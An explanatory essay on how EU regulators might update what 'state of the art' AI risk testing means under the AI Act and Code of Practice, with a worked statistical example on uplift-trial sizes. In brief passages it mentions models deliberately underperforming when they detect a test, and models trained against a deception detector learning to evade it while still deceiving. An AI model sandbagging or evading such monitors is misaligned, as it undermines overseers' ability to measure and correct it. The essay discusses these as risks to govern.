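# How regulators update what they expect of AI developers: finding gaps, gathering outside evidence and using a scientific panel

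## What EU law asks of AI developers and why the answer keeps changing

A regulatory expectation is what a regulator will accept, at a given time, as adequate compliance with a broadly worded duty. Legislators often write safety duties broadly on purpose, because a rule that names a particular test or safeguard becomes outdated once engineers find a better one. Somebody then has to work out what the duty currently requires, and update that answer as circumstances change. For artificial intelligence, the European Union offers the most concrete example of this problem. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that build the most capable AI models to test them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but does not list those tools.

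### The duties and the developers who owe them

The Act covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The Act calls such a supplier a "provider", though "developer" is the more familiar word. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models.

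Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act defines this as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the legislators chose the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from a panel of scientists.

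The number of companies this covers is uncertain. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties assumed 5 to 15 developers. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put the number of models over the threshold at about 33 in July 2025. One company can have several models over the threshold, so both figures could be right. But the drafters also cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years and urged the Commission to adjust the test.

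Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection.

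EU law describes much of what AI developers must do in broad terms. Prović, a policy officer at the Commission's AI Office writing for the think tank Interface, describes this breadth as deliberate because specific rules risk becoming obsolete before they take effect, but notes that vague rules leave companies guessing. The EU usually addresses this uncertainty with a harmonised standard, a technical document that the European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards take years to write, and the duties were to begin in August 2025, so the EU needed something sooner.

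### What the Code of Practice adds

The stopgap was the *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary text that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to Prović, 13 prominent scientists led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments commented on it. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last, by far the longest, concerns systemic risk.

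The Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the four duties. A signatory (a developer that has signed the Code or one of its chapters) first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. It then identifies the risks of each model, which must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory evaluates the model for each risk, models how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. It compares the result with the criteria it set in its Framework, allows a safety margin, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release.

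Parts of the chapter are exact. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Its security must take account of outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. But the chapter gives no figure for the central question of how much risk is tolerable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) pointed out that developers decide the acceptable level themselves. The chapter constrains them by requiring them to decide it in advance.

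### What a signature is worth in law

Published accounts disagree about the legal benefit of signing the Code. The Act does not support CSET's claim that the Code offered a "presumption of conformity", a phrase other commentary has repeated. Under such a presumption, regulators would assume that a company that followed the Code had complied with the Act.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only compliance with a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. A developer that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission an adequate alternative means of compliance.

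In July 2026, EU legislators made clear in recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not lay down a rule, but this one agrees with the operative articles and with the Code, whose drafters conceded in its opening objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

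The distinction would matter in a dispute. If a company had a presumption of compliance, the regulator would have to show that it had broken the law despite following the text. A signatory has less protection. It can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission can decide that the evidence is not enough, for instance because the company's tests were adequate in 2025 but outdated by 2027.

On 1 August 2025, the Commission accepted the Code as a route to compliance by publishing an opinion that it "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, as reported in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The original Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, which is a binding legal measure, but the Omnibus removed that power. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the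 duties and publishes its conclusion. Article 53(4) still contains the words "approved code of practice", but according to recital 41 developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may still set common rules by implementing act.

### A standard that moves without amendment

Many of the Code's requirements rely on phrases such as "best practices" and "state of the art". The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, calls such phrases "dynamic references". What they require can change while the text stays the same. The drafters used them so that the Code would keep up with the technology without constant formal revision.

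The glossary of the *Code of Practice* describes three levels of practice, each more advanced than the last. A "best practice" is whatever developers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "More innovative" methods go further still. Much of the chapter requires measures to be "appropriate", which can mean any of the three levels, provided that the measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose.

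A signatory cannot prove that a method is state of the art merely by showing that its competitors use it, because the state of the art is by definition ahead of what those competitors have accepted. It may be found in an academic paper or in one rival's laboratory.

The phrase "state of the art" matters mainly in the rules on finding out how dangerous a model is. Measure 3.2 requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Measures 3.3 and 3.4 set the same standard for risk modelling and for estimating probability and severity. Appendix 3 extends it to elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, and to checks on whether safeguards hold up under attack. Signatories must also keep the Framework as a whole at least state of the art.

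Measure 5.1 uses softer wording for safety mitigations, requiring them to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. But in the chapter's first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception looks narrow for the gravest risks, because conclusive proof of safety is hard to obtain.

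Requirements can become stricter without any change to the text, as with elicitation. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use techniques that minimise the chance that testers will underestimate a model because they did not push it hard enough, or fail to notice that it is deliberately underperforming because it has detected the test. Signatories must at least match the skill of the malicious users they are worried about, and test the model with the kinds of tools it will have in real use. New research, new attack techniques or a new product built on the model can therefore raise the requirement, so a developer that repeats last year's test exactly may no longer meet it.

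### What the Act and the Code leave open

Which measures qualify remains unsettled. Measure 3.2 gives examples of evaluation methods, from question sets and benchmarks to studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task, but it doesn't rank them or set a minimum combination. The requirements for risk estimation are looser still. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, but the examples of an acceptable result range from numerical estimates of probabilities and damages to the word "moderate". Two developers could therefore do work of very different depth and both believe they had met the standard.

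It is also unclear who settles competing claims. The developer makes the first judgement, and under Measure 10.1 it must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks. In another recital, the signatories agree that an alternative method with equal or better safety results and greater efficiency should count as an advance in the state of the art and merit wider adoption. The drafters did not say who would decide whether a method meets that standard. They did say that the chapter should be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so the AI Office could decide such questions, but they set out no procedure for doing so.

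The Code sets deadlines for review but does not specify when an older evaluation method stops being good enough. Signatories must reassess their Frameworks at least every 12 months and, with some exceptions, update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months. A material improvement in evaluation methods can also oblige a signatory to update a report "within a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for the update. If a university group publishes a much better test in March, a developer cannot tell from the Code whether the AI Office will expect that test in April, in the next scheduled report, or only after other companies have tried it.

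In a statement issued with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter asked the Commission for regular reviews (perhaps every two years), emergency updates in rare cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", but sets no timetable.

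### The EU bodies and the enforcement timetable

Four bodies help answer these questions. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a task national authorities do not share. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing a code. The Advisory Forum is the channel for stakeholders from various sectors and has 174 members, according to PulseAugur's *EU AI Act establishes expert panels and releases content labeling code*. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to the Commission, they alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models.

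The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The EU AI Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

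Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission meant to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel during the year in between. The panel's members started only in June 2026, so their alerts could have covered two months of that year at most. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The AI Office therefore has the power to enforce a standard, but no one has authoritatively stated what that standard now requires.

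### Three positions

In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Office should run a standing process to monitor gaps in developers' risk management, take evidence from anyone and formally assess that evidence with the Scientific Panel's help. A gap is a risk, or part of one, for which developers' current measures are missing or inadequate. A rival view is that industry practice and technical standards should define "state of the art", because the people who build and test models know best what works. Others would let expectations change only through formal revision of the rules, so that developers can read in advance what the law requires.

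The three positions differ on four points: whether a regulator can find the gaps, whose evidence should count, how much a scientific panel should decide, and how and how quickly a finding becomes an expectation.

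## The case for a standing process open to outside evidence

Eder and colleagues published their proposal on 29 April 2026, about three months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The memo came from The Future Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Specialists in AI and other high-risk fields discussed an early version at a workshop on 22 October 2025, and some of them are among the final memo's 17 authors. Another author, Marta Ziosi, had been a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the memo draws on some inside knowledge of the text. It has no official status.

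### Why acceptance by developers is not enough

The central argument starts from the Code's glossary, which places the state of the art beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. If developers' acceptance were the test for both, the two terms would mean the same thing and the drafters would have had no reason to define both. Eder and colleagues conclude that somebody other than the developers must validate what counts as the state of the art. They give that role to what they call the broader expert ecosystem, made up of academics, civil society groups and independent specialists as well as the companies.

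On this view, a method becomes state of the art by surviving scientific scrutiny, however few companies use it. Anyone can advance the state of the art if the supporting claims are robust. Eder and colleagues give three examples of how to show that a claim is robust: peer review, independent reproduction, and expert elicitation (collecting specialists' judgements in a structured way).

In practice, letting developers' acceptance set the standard would also let the companies that owe the duty control how demanding it is. Suppose every developer uses the same cheap test for dangerous cyber capabilities, and a university group shows that the test misses half of what a model can do. The test would still count as adequate until the companies chose to abandon it. They could keep it without colluding, because each would only have to notice that a better test costs more and that no rival has adopted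 it.

It is hard to dispute that developers' acceptance cannot settle what is state of the art, because this follows from the definitions. The claim that a wide community of experts must settle it is less secure, since a standards body or the AI Office alone could do so instead. One could also read "forefront" as a matter of fact, so that the best method is state of the art whether or not anyone has validated it. But a regulator cannot enforce a fact that nobody has established, and the glossary lists "research" first among the things that have a forefront. The text rules out developers as the sole judges and makes outside experts the most natural alternative, though not the only one.

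Under the proposal, anyone may submit evidence, but the AI Office decides what follows from it. The proposal is therefore also less radical than the phrase "the expert ecosystem determines the state of the art" might suggest.

### The three criteria

A regulator that accepts evidence from anyone needs a way to compare the submissions. Eder and colleagues propose counting a measure as state of the art if it is available, proportionate and verifiable, and they say all three criteria have precedents in EU law.

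Availability means that developers could adopt the measure, so a promising idea that nobody can yet make work does not qualify. The nearest equivalent in EU law is the Industrial Emissions Directive, which requires large industrial plants to meet the standard of the "best available techniques". Under the directive, a technique is available only if it has reached a scale at which the industry can use it in economically and technically viable conditions. Eder and colleagues add that a method's developer may disclose only part of it if publishing it in full would create a security risk or make the method less effective. For example, published test questions about dangerous biology may help an attacker. They may also end up in the training data of the next model, which would then score well from memory. The test's designers could publish its structure and scoring rules but withhold the questions.

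Proportionality has the longest legal history and is a binding principle of EU law. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how it would apply to tests of AI models. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, and the article grew out of workshops the Office convened. To be proportionate, an EU measure must be suitable, meaning that it is at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

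Mougan and colleagues define an evaluation's effectiveness as how much it reveals about the risk in question. They judge this by whether the test is realistic, sensitive to real changes in performance, specific to the risk and rigorous as a measurement. Burden covers the money, computing power and staff time the test uses, and how far it intrudes on the company's business. Necessary evaluations lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other test gives as much information with less burden. Eder and colleagues similarly write that a measure should sit at the "optimal frontier" of effectiveness and burden.

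The frontier narrows the choice of tests but rarely leaves only one, as the main example in the *Science* article shows. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it points the model to the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this respect, but success is only weak evidence that it is. BountyBench reproduces more of the conditions in which security professionals work, and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. None of the three can be replaced by a cheaper one that gives as much information, so all three are on the frontier. "State of the art" therefore cannot just mean the most demanding test. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting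 with the cheap test and moving to the expensive ones if the result is worrying or unclear.

The precautionary principle qualifies this criterion. Where a risk is high or poorly understood, Eder and colleagues would accept a more demanding measure even at greater cost. Mougan and colleagues take a similar position in arguing for testing in stages. They say evaluators should continue until they are adequately confident in their estimate of the risk, and they give the need for that confidence heavy weight against the burden of testing.

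Verifiability means that people outside the company can check the claim. The developer or researcher must document the method openly and, if the claim rests on an experiment, the results must be reproducible. The most direct legal support for this is the *Code of Practice*, which requires reproducible evaluations and suggests ways to show reproducibility, such as peer review, having independent third parties repeat the work, or securely releasing data and code to the AI Office. Signatories have already agreed to those terms, but a developer that did not sign could object that it has not.

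### Three steps and five recommendations

The criteria need somebody to apply them, and Eder and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps.

The cycle begins with monitoring. The AI Office, with help from outside experts, compiles a list of gaps in developers' risk management. It looks for them especially after a change such as the appearance of a new risk. Its sources include the developers' own reports and the research literature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what outsiders can contribute. It catalogues unsolved problems in the field and identifies who is best placed to work on each. About half of the people who wrote the memo also worked on this paper.

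The second step, innovation and evidence sharing, aims to close these gaps. Anyone can take part, including developers, university laboratories, civil society groups and independent specialists. They do the research, devise a measure that might close a gap, and send it to the AI Office with the supporting evidence, sharing it more widely where that is safe. At present the AI Office chairs a narrower forum, the Signatory Taskforce. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the Taskforce discusses new research and evidence that bear on the Code, but its members are companies that have signed it.

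In the last step, the AI Office assesses the submitted measures against the three criteria, consulting the Scientific Panel where necessary. It then announces whether the state of the art has changed. The Code leaves that question open, and developers can plan around a public answer.

Eder and colleagues make five recommendations to the AI Office to put this into practice:

1. Issue guidance on how to assess a claim, for instance on how to judge whether a risk management measure is effective.
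2. Create secure channels through which people can submit and share evidence.
3. Give the Scientific Panel a formal supporting role, so that it can deliver opinions on claims that are contested or would have large consequences.
4. Collect structured information regularly from existing networks, including leading researchers, national AI safety and security institutes and the Network of Evaluators.
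5. Keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

The fourth is the easiest because the AI Office has already begun it. The workshops behind the *Science* article were meetings of the Network of Evaluators, and they produced a usable account of proportionality within months of the Code's publication. The other four would take new staff time. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter had already called for a dramatic increase in the AI Office's funding and staff, considering only the duties that existed then.

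### A worked example: how many people does a trial need?

The following case is constructed. It takes one plausible requirement, that trials must be large enough, through the whole process.

Suppose that developers run human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Each developer gives 30 volunteers the model and ordinary internet access, gives another 30 internet access alone, and counts how many in each group succeed at a hazardous laboratory task. Without the model, 20% succeed. Several developers report no statistically significant difference between the groups and conclude that their models give little help.

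That conclusion may be unsafe, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size is its statistical power. With *n* people in each group, a true success rate of *p*₁ without the model and *p*₂ with it, and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the power is approximately

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{|p_2-p_1|}{\sqrt{\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]/n}}-1.96\right)$$

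where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the model really doubles the success rate, from 20% to 40%. With 30 people per group the fraction comes to 0.20/0.115, or 1.73. Subtracting 1.96 leaves −0.23, and Φ(−0.23) is about 0.41. The trial has a 41% chance of detecting the doubling and a 59% chance of missing it. If exactly 6 people succeed in one group and 12 in the other, the result does not reach significance.

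Turning the formula round gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of missing a real effect. For a 5% test with 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% requires *n* = 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or 79 after rounding up. Detecting a rise half that size, from 20% to 30%, requires *n* = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290, which is nearly four times as many.

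| People per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% | Chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% | Largest rise still plausible if both groups score 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% | 14% | 20 points |
| 79 | 80% | 31% | 12 points |
| 290 | over 99% | 80% | 6.5 points |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A developer that tests 30 people per group and finds no difference at all cannot rule out that its model doubles the success rate.

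**Monitoring.** Developers describe in their Model Reports how they ran each evaluation, so the AI Office can see the group sizes. A statistician from the Network of Evaluators does the calculation above and reports the problem. The gap is in the developers' ability to measure a risk that everyone already knew about. But to call the trials inadequate, the AI Office needs a view on how large a rise would matter. Groups of 79 are large enough if only a doubling would be dangerous, but far too small if a rise of ten points would be. Statistics cannot settle which rise matters, because that depends on how bad the harm would be and how many people might attempt it.

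The regulator receives three submissions, all with correct calculations. A university group proposes 79 people per group, or 158 in all. A civil society organisation wants 290 per group, or 580 in all. A developer proposes keeping its groups at 30 people and acting on weaker evidence. It would test only for an increase and accept a 20% chance of a false alarm, which raises its chance of detecting a doubling from 41% to 81%. After an alarm, it would run a second trial with 79 people per group to confirm the result.

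The AI Office now applies the criteria, starting with availability. Recruiting 158 volunteers is clearly feasible. Recruiting 580 is feasible if the trial studies untrained people, but much harder if it studies people with a doctorate in virology. The developer can publish the group sizes and the analysis, and show the hazardous task only to the AI Office.

Mougan and colleagues treat sample size as one of the factors that change both the burden and the effectiveness of a test. Among trials with 30, 79 and 290 people per group, each larger trial gives more information but imposes a greater burden. All three could be efficient, in that no other test would give as much information with less burden, so the AI Office has to weigh information against burden to decide which size is proportionate.

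If the developer judges the second trial on its own, its two-stage plan will detect a real doubling only about 65% of the time, against 80% for the university's single trial, because the doubling has to trigger the alarm in the first trial and show up again in the second. If the model gives no real help, the plan needs only about 92 volunteers on average, because it stops after the first trial four times out of five. The Code's drafters wanted to reward such efficiency only where the safety result is equal or better, and here it is worse. The developer could fix this with a larger second trial or by pooling the data from both trials.

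The usual error rates should be reconsidered too. Ordinary research conventionally accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss because its main worry is a false discovery. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a miss is arguably worse, and the precautionary principle supports that view. Swapping the two rates would take 86 people per group, seven more than the usual rates require. The chance of missing a doubling would fall from 20% to 5%, but the AI Office would have to accept a 20% chance of a false alarm. An expectation should therefore specify the error rates as well as the size of the trial.

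Anyone can check the arithmetic in a few minutes, but a completed trial is harder to verify. The AI Office can repeat the analysis with the anonymised data, but it cannot tell whether the developer recruited unusually weak volunteers or gave them too little time. Only a new trial would show that, and it would cost as much as the old one. The AI Office would have to decide whether repeating the analysis is enough.

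The process might end with a rule instead of a number. Under this rule, a trial would need at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest rise that would change the developer's decision about release, and the developer would have to report the largest rise that the result doesn't rule out. The rule would suit different tasks and baselines. But it would also give developers an incentive to claim that only a very large rise would change their decision, because detecting a large rise takes fewer volunteers. The AI Office would therefore have to review that figure too, although the process would have given it a precise question to settle in place of a vague phrase.

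### Where the criteria conflict

In the example the criteria mostly agree, but they will sometimes conflict, and the sharpest conflict is between verifiability and secrecy. The central argument relies on wide scrutiny, yet some of the most important tests concern weapons or cyberattacks, and their designers cannot safely publish them. Eder and colleagues propose partial disclosure, secure channels for evidence and restricted access to parts of the register. These measures allow scrutiny only by a small group of cleared reviewers, not a broad expert community, and the scrutiny therefore depends heavily on who those reviewers are. For some methods, researchers could publish the evidence that a test predicts real-world ability and withhold the test's content.

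Proportionality has a different weakness, in that it requires somebody to know how effective a measure is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world is still limited. Nobody can place a measure on a frontier of effectiveness and burden if its effectiveness is largely unknown. Eder and colleagues seem aware of this, since they first ask the AI Office for guidance on judging effectiveness. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that methods for comparing evaluations do not yet exist, and list them as future research.

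Until they exist, regulators have to rely on the precautionary principle more than is comfortable. The principle applies when a risk is uncertain, as most serious AI risks are, so a regulator could invoke it almost everywhere, and proportionality would then restrain the regulator very little. Testing in stages is the best available safeguard, because it ties each additional burden to what an earlier test found. But the testing needs a stopping point, and "adequate confidence" is a sensible one only if somebody defines what counts as adequate.

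It is unclear which developers a measure must be feasible for to count as available. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the company's size and capacity, but a forefront is the same for everyone. If the AI Office set the standard by the weakest company, it would fall well short of the forefront. If it set the standard by the richest, smaller developers might be unable to comply. The Code allows small firms to comply in simpler ways, and its recitals encourage developers to share methods and infrastructure. Sharing could greatly reduce the number of volunteers needed for trials. Five developers that each ran the larger trial separately would need 2,900 volunteers in total. If they ran it together with a single control group, they would need 1,740, although comparing several models with the same control group requires some extra care in the analysis.

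### When experts disagree

A process that takes evidence from anyone will receive contradictory evidence, even among submissions that meet the standard of robustness. Peer review, reproduction and expert elicitation are also not equally strong. A reproduced experiment and a survey of specialists' opinions could support opposite conclusions, and both would be legitimate submissions.

In Eder and colleagues' approach, the AI Office makes the assessment and can ask the Scientific Panel for an opinion on a contested claim. This improves on the Code, which has no procedure for such disputes. EU law would also give the AI Office's decision some protection. As Mougan and colleagues note, the Court of Justice has held since 1991 that the Commission must have room for judgement where a procedure involves complex technical evaluations.

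Naming a judge does not provide a rule for deciding, however, and the Panel's members may disagree. What the AI Office should do then depends on the kind of disagreement. Suppose two members disagree about the trial in the example. If one thinks untrained volunteers are a good guide to what real attackers could do and the other does not, they disagree about a fact. More research might settle it, and in the meantime the AI Office can ask which side has the better evidence. If they agree on every fact but one would tolerate a rise of ten points and the other would not, they disagree about how much risk the public should bear. No experiment can settle that, and scientific expertise gives neither of them a special right to decide it. Mougan and colleagues accurately call the final choice of an evaluation a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", but this leaves open who should make the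 normative part.

A workable rule would have the Panel report the two kinds of disagreement separately, with any minority view and its reasons, and let the AI Office decide how much risk is tolerable, since it is answerable for that decision. The rule would also have to specify what developers must do during the dispute. If the old expectation stands until the experts agree, anyone who benefits from it has a motive to prolong the dispute. If the stricter measure applies at once, a single well-presented study could impose large costs on the whole industry and later turn out to be wrong. The memo's precautionary qualification favours the stricter measure where the possible harm is grave. For lesser risks the case for waiting is stronger, particularly if the AI Office sets a deadline for its decision.

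## The case for following industry practice and technical standards

When experts disagree, a regulator could expect only what competent developers already do and what standards bodies have agreed. Outside researchers could still propose better safety measures, but they would have to persuade the engineers before the regulator acted.

No single source sets out this view as a full theory of the state of the art, but the arguments behind several statements, mostly about the Code, together form one. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it said that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum had a critical role in establishing common safety practices and evaluation standards. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Meta refused to sign the Code, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures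 that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google signed, but warned against requirements that could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, called the burden on AI developers disproportionate.

### Feasibility, predictability and inside knowledge

A measure that several companies already use is feasible, and there is already evidence of whether it works on a large model and how long it delays a release. The Code draws a good deal on existing practice. Prović notes that the Code's Safety and Security Framework mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, and adds details such as risk thresholds set in advance. By November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year.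 These frameworks show that companies can write such plans, but they are much weaker evidence that companies can carry them out.

Developers also want to know where their duties stop. When the European Commission invited companies to sign the Code, it promised them "greater predictability" because it would focus its enforcement on whether they kept to the text. European medical device law shows what can happen when a duty has no accepted stopping point. It required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts that the Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh cost against safety, and the standard's European version then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and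 some consultants told their clients to keep the cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. In practice, assessors came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done enough, which made the duty workable.

Developers also have information that outsiders lack, since only they can see in detail how people use their models after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told companies in July 2026 that such data can complement tests done before release. A university group that designs a test without this information may measure the wrong thing. This is a good reason for the regulator to listen to developers, but not to defer to them, because a company with exclusive knowledge can also withhold an inconvenient finding.

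Untested ideas can do harm too. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for people who write standards, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) label some measures "experimental" because researchers know little about their drawbacks. They also note that a measure can itself be a source of risk. Suppose a paper describes a detector for deceptive reasoning in AI models, and a regulator quickly expects every developer to train its models against it. The training might produce models that evade the detector and still deceive, and the whole industry would lose a useful warning sign at once. Waiting until a few developers have tried the idea would limit the damage.

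### Accepted good practice and the Kalkar decision

The Commission itself has defined the state of the art in this cautious way. In 2023 it asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. In the request, which Gipiškis and colleagues quote, it described the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice in technology". It added that the term "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". The wording closely follows ISO 14971, the medical device standard that caused the trouble over cost.

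A measure therefore has to be both accepted and mature. The definition excludes workable methods that the field has not accepted and widely praised research that nobody has turned into a usable tool.

German law distinguishes more levels of strictness. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the Atomic Energy Act was precise enough to govern the licensing of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Act required the precautions necessary under "the state of science and technology" without listing them. The court upheld this wording, reasoning that a fixed list would protect people less well as knowledge advanced. It also compared the formula with two less demanding ones in other German statutes.

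The least demanding standard refers to the "generally accepted rules of technology". To apply it, an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think, but the law then always lags behind new developments. Where a statute refers to the "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*), the standard is set at the forefront of technical development, and a measure no longer needs general acceptance. Officials and judges then have to consider engineers' disagreements and decide for themselves what is necessary and suitable. Under the "state of science and technology", the authority must require whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet build them, it must refuse the licence.

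| Formula | What decides | Does a measure need wide acceptance? | Does it have to be feasible already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar: generally accepted rules of technology | Prevailing view of practitioners | Yes | Yes |
| Kalkar: state of the art | Front of technical development | No | Yes |
| Kalkar: state of science and technology | Latest scientific knowledge | No | No |
| Standardisation request: state of the art | Consolidated findings and accepted good practice | Yes | Yes |
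| Code: best practice | Acceptance among developers of systemic-risk models | Yes | In effect, yes |
| Code: state of the art | Forefront of research, governance and technology | No | Not specified |

The Commission's request and the Code thus use "state of the art" to mean different things. In the request, it is close to the least demanding German formula and to what the Code calls best practice. In the Code, it is at least as demanding as the German standard of the same name, and the word "research" pushes it toward a stricter standard. Eder and colleagues would limit it by requiring that a measure be available.

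Suppose a university group publishes a better test for dangerous cyber capabilities, a second laboratory reproduces the results, and no developer uses the test. Developers could ignore it under the request's definition until it became common practice, but a signatory might have to adopt it under the Code's. The strictest Kalkar formula would also block a release if the necessary safeguard did not exist. The Code can block a release too, because a separate rule allows a signatory to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

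The difference matters most for developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, because signatories have accepted its definition and the AI Act does not define "state of the art". A developer that has not signed could point to the Commission's own request. But that request concerned high-risk systems, for which Article 8 uses the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, omits "generally acknowledged", which suggests that legislators did not want general acceptance to be the test there. The company could reply that Article 55 also calls for "standardised protocols", and that a single laboratory's method is hardly standardised. That reply is weaker, since "standardised" may only mean that testers follow a fixed and repeatable procedure.

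### The Signatory Taskforce

A regulator that bases its expectations on industry practice needs a way to find out what that practice is. For the Code, the main channel is the Signatory Taskforce, which helps companies apply the Code coherently. According to BABL AI, most signatories have joined, the Taskforce must meet at least once a year, and its meetings may include updates on what the regulator expects. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, from Google and Microsoft to small European firms, and says that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models, so only a handful of members' practices are relevant to it.

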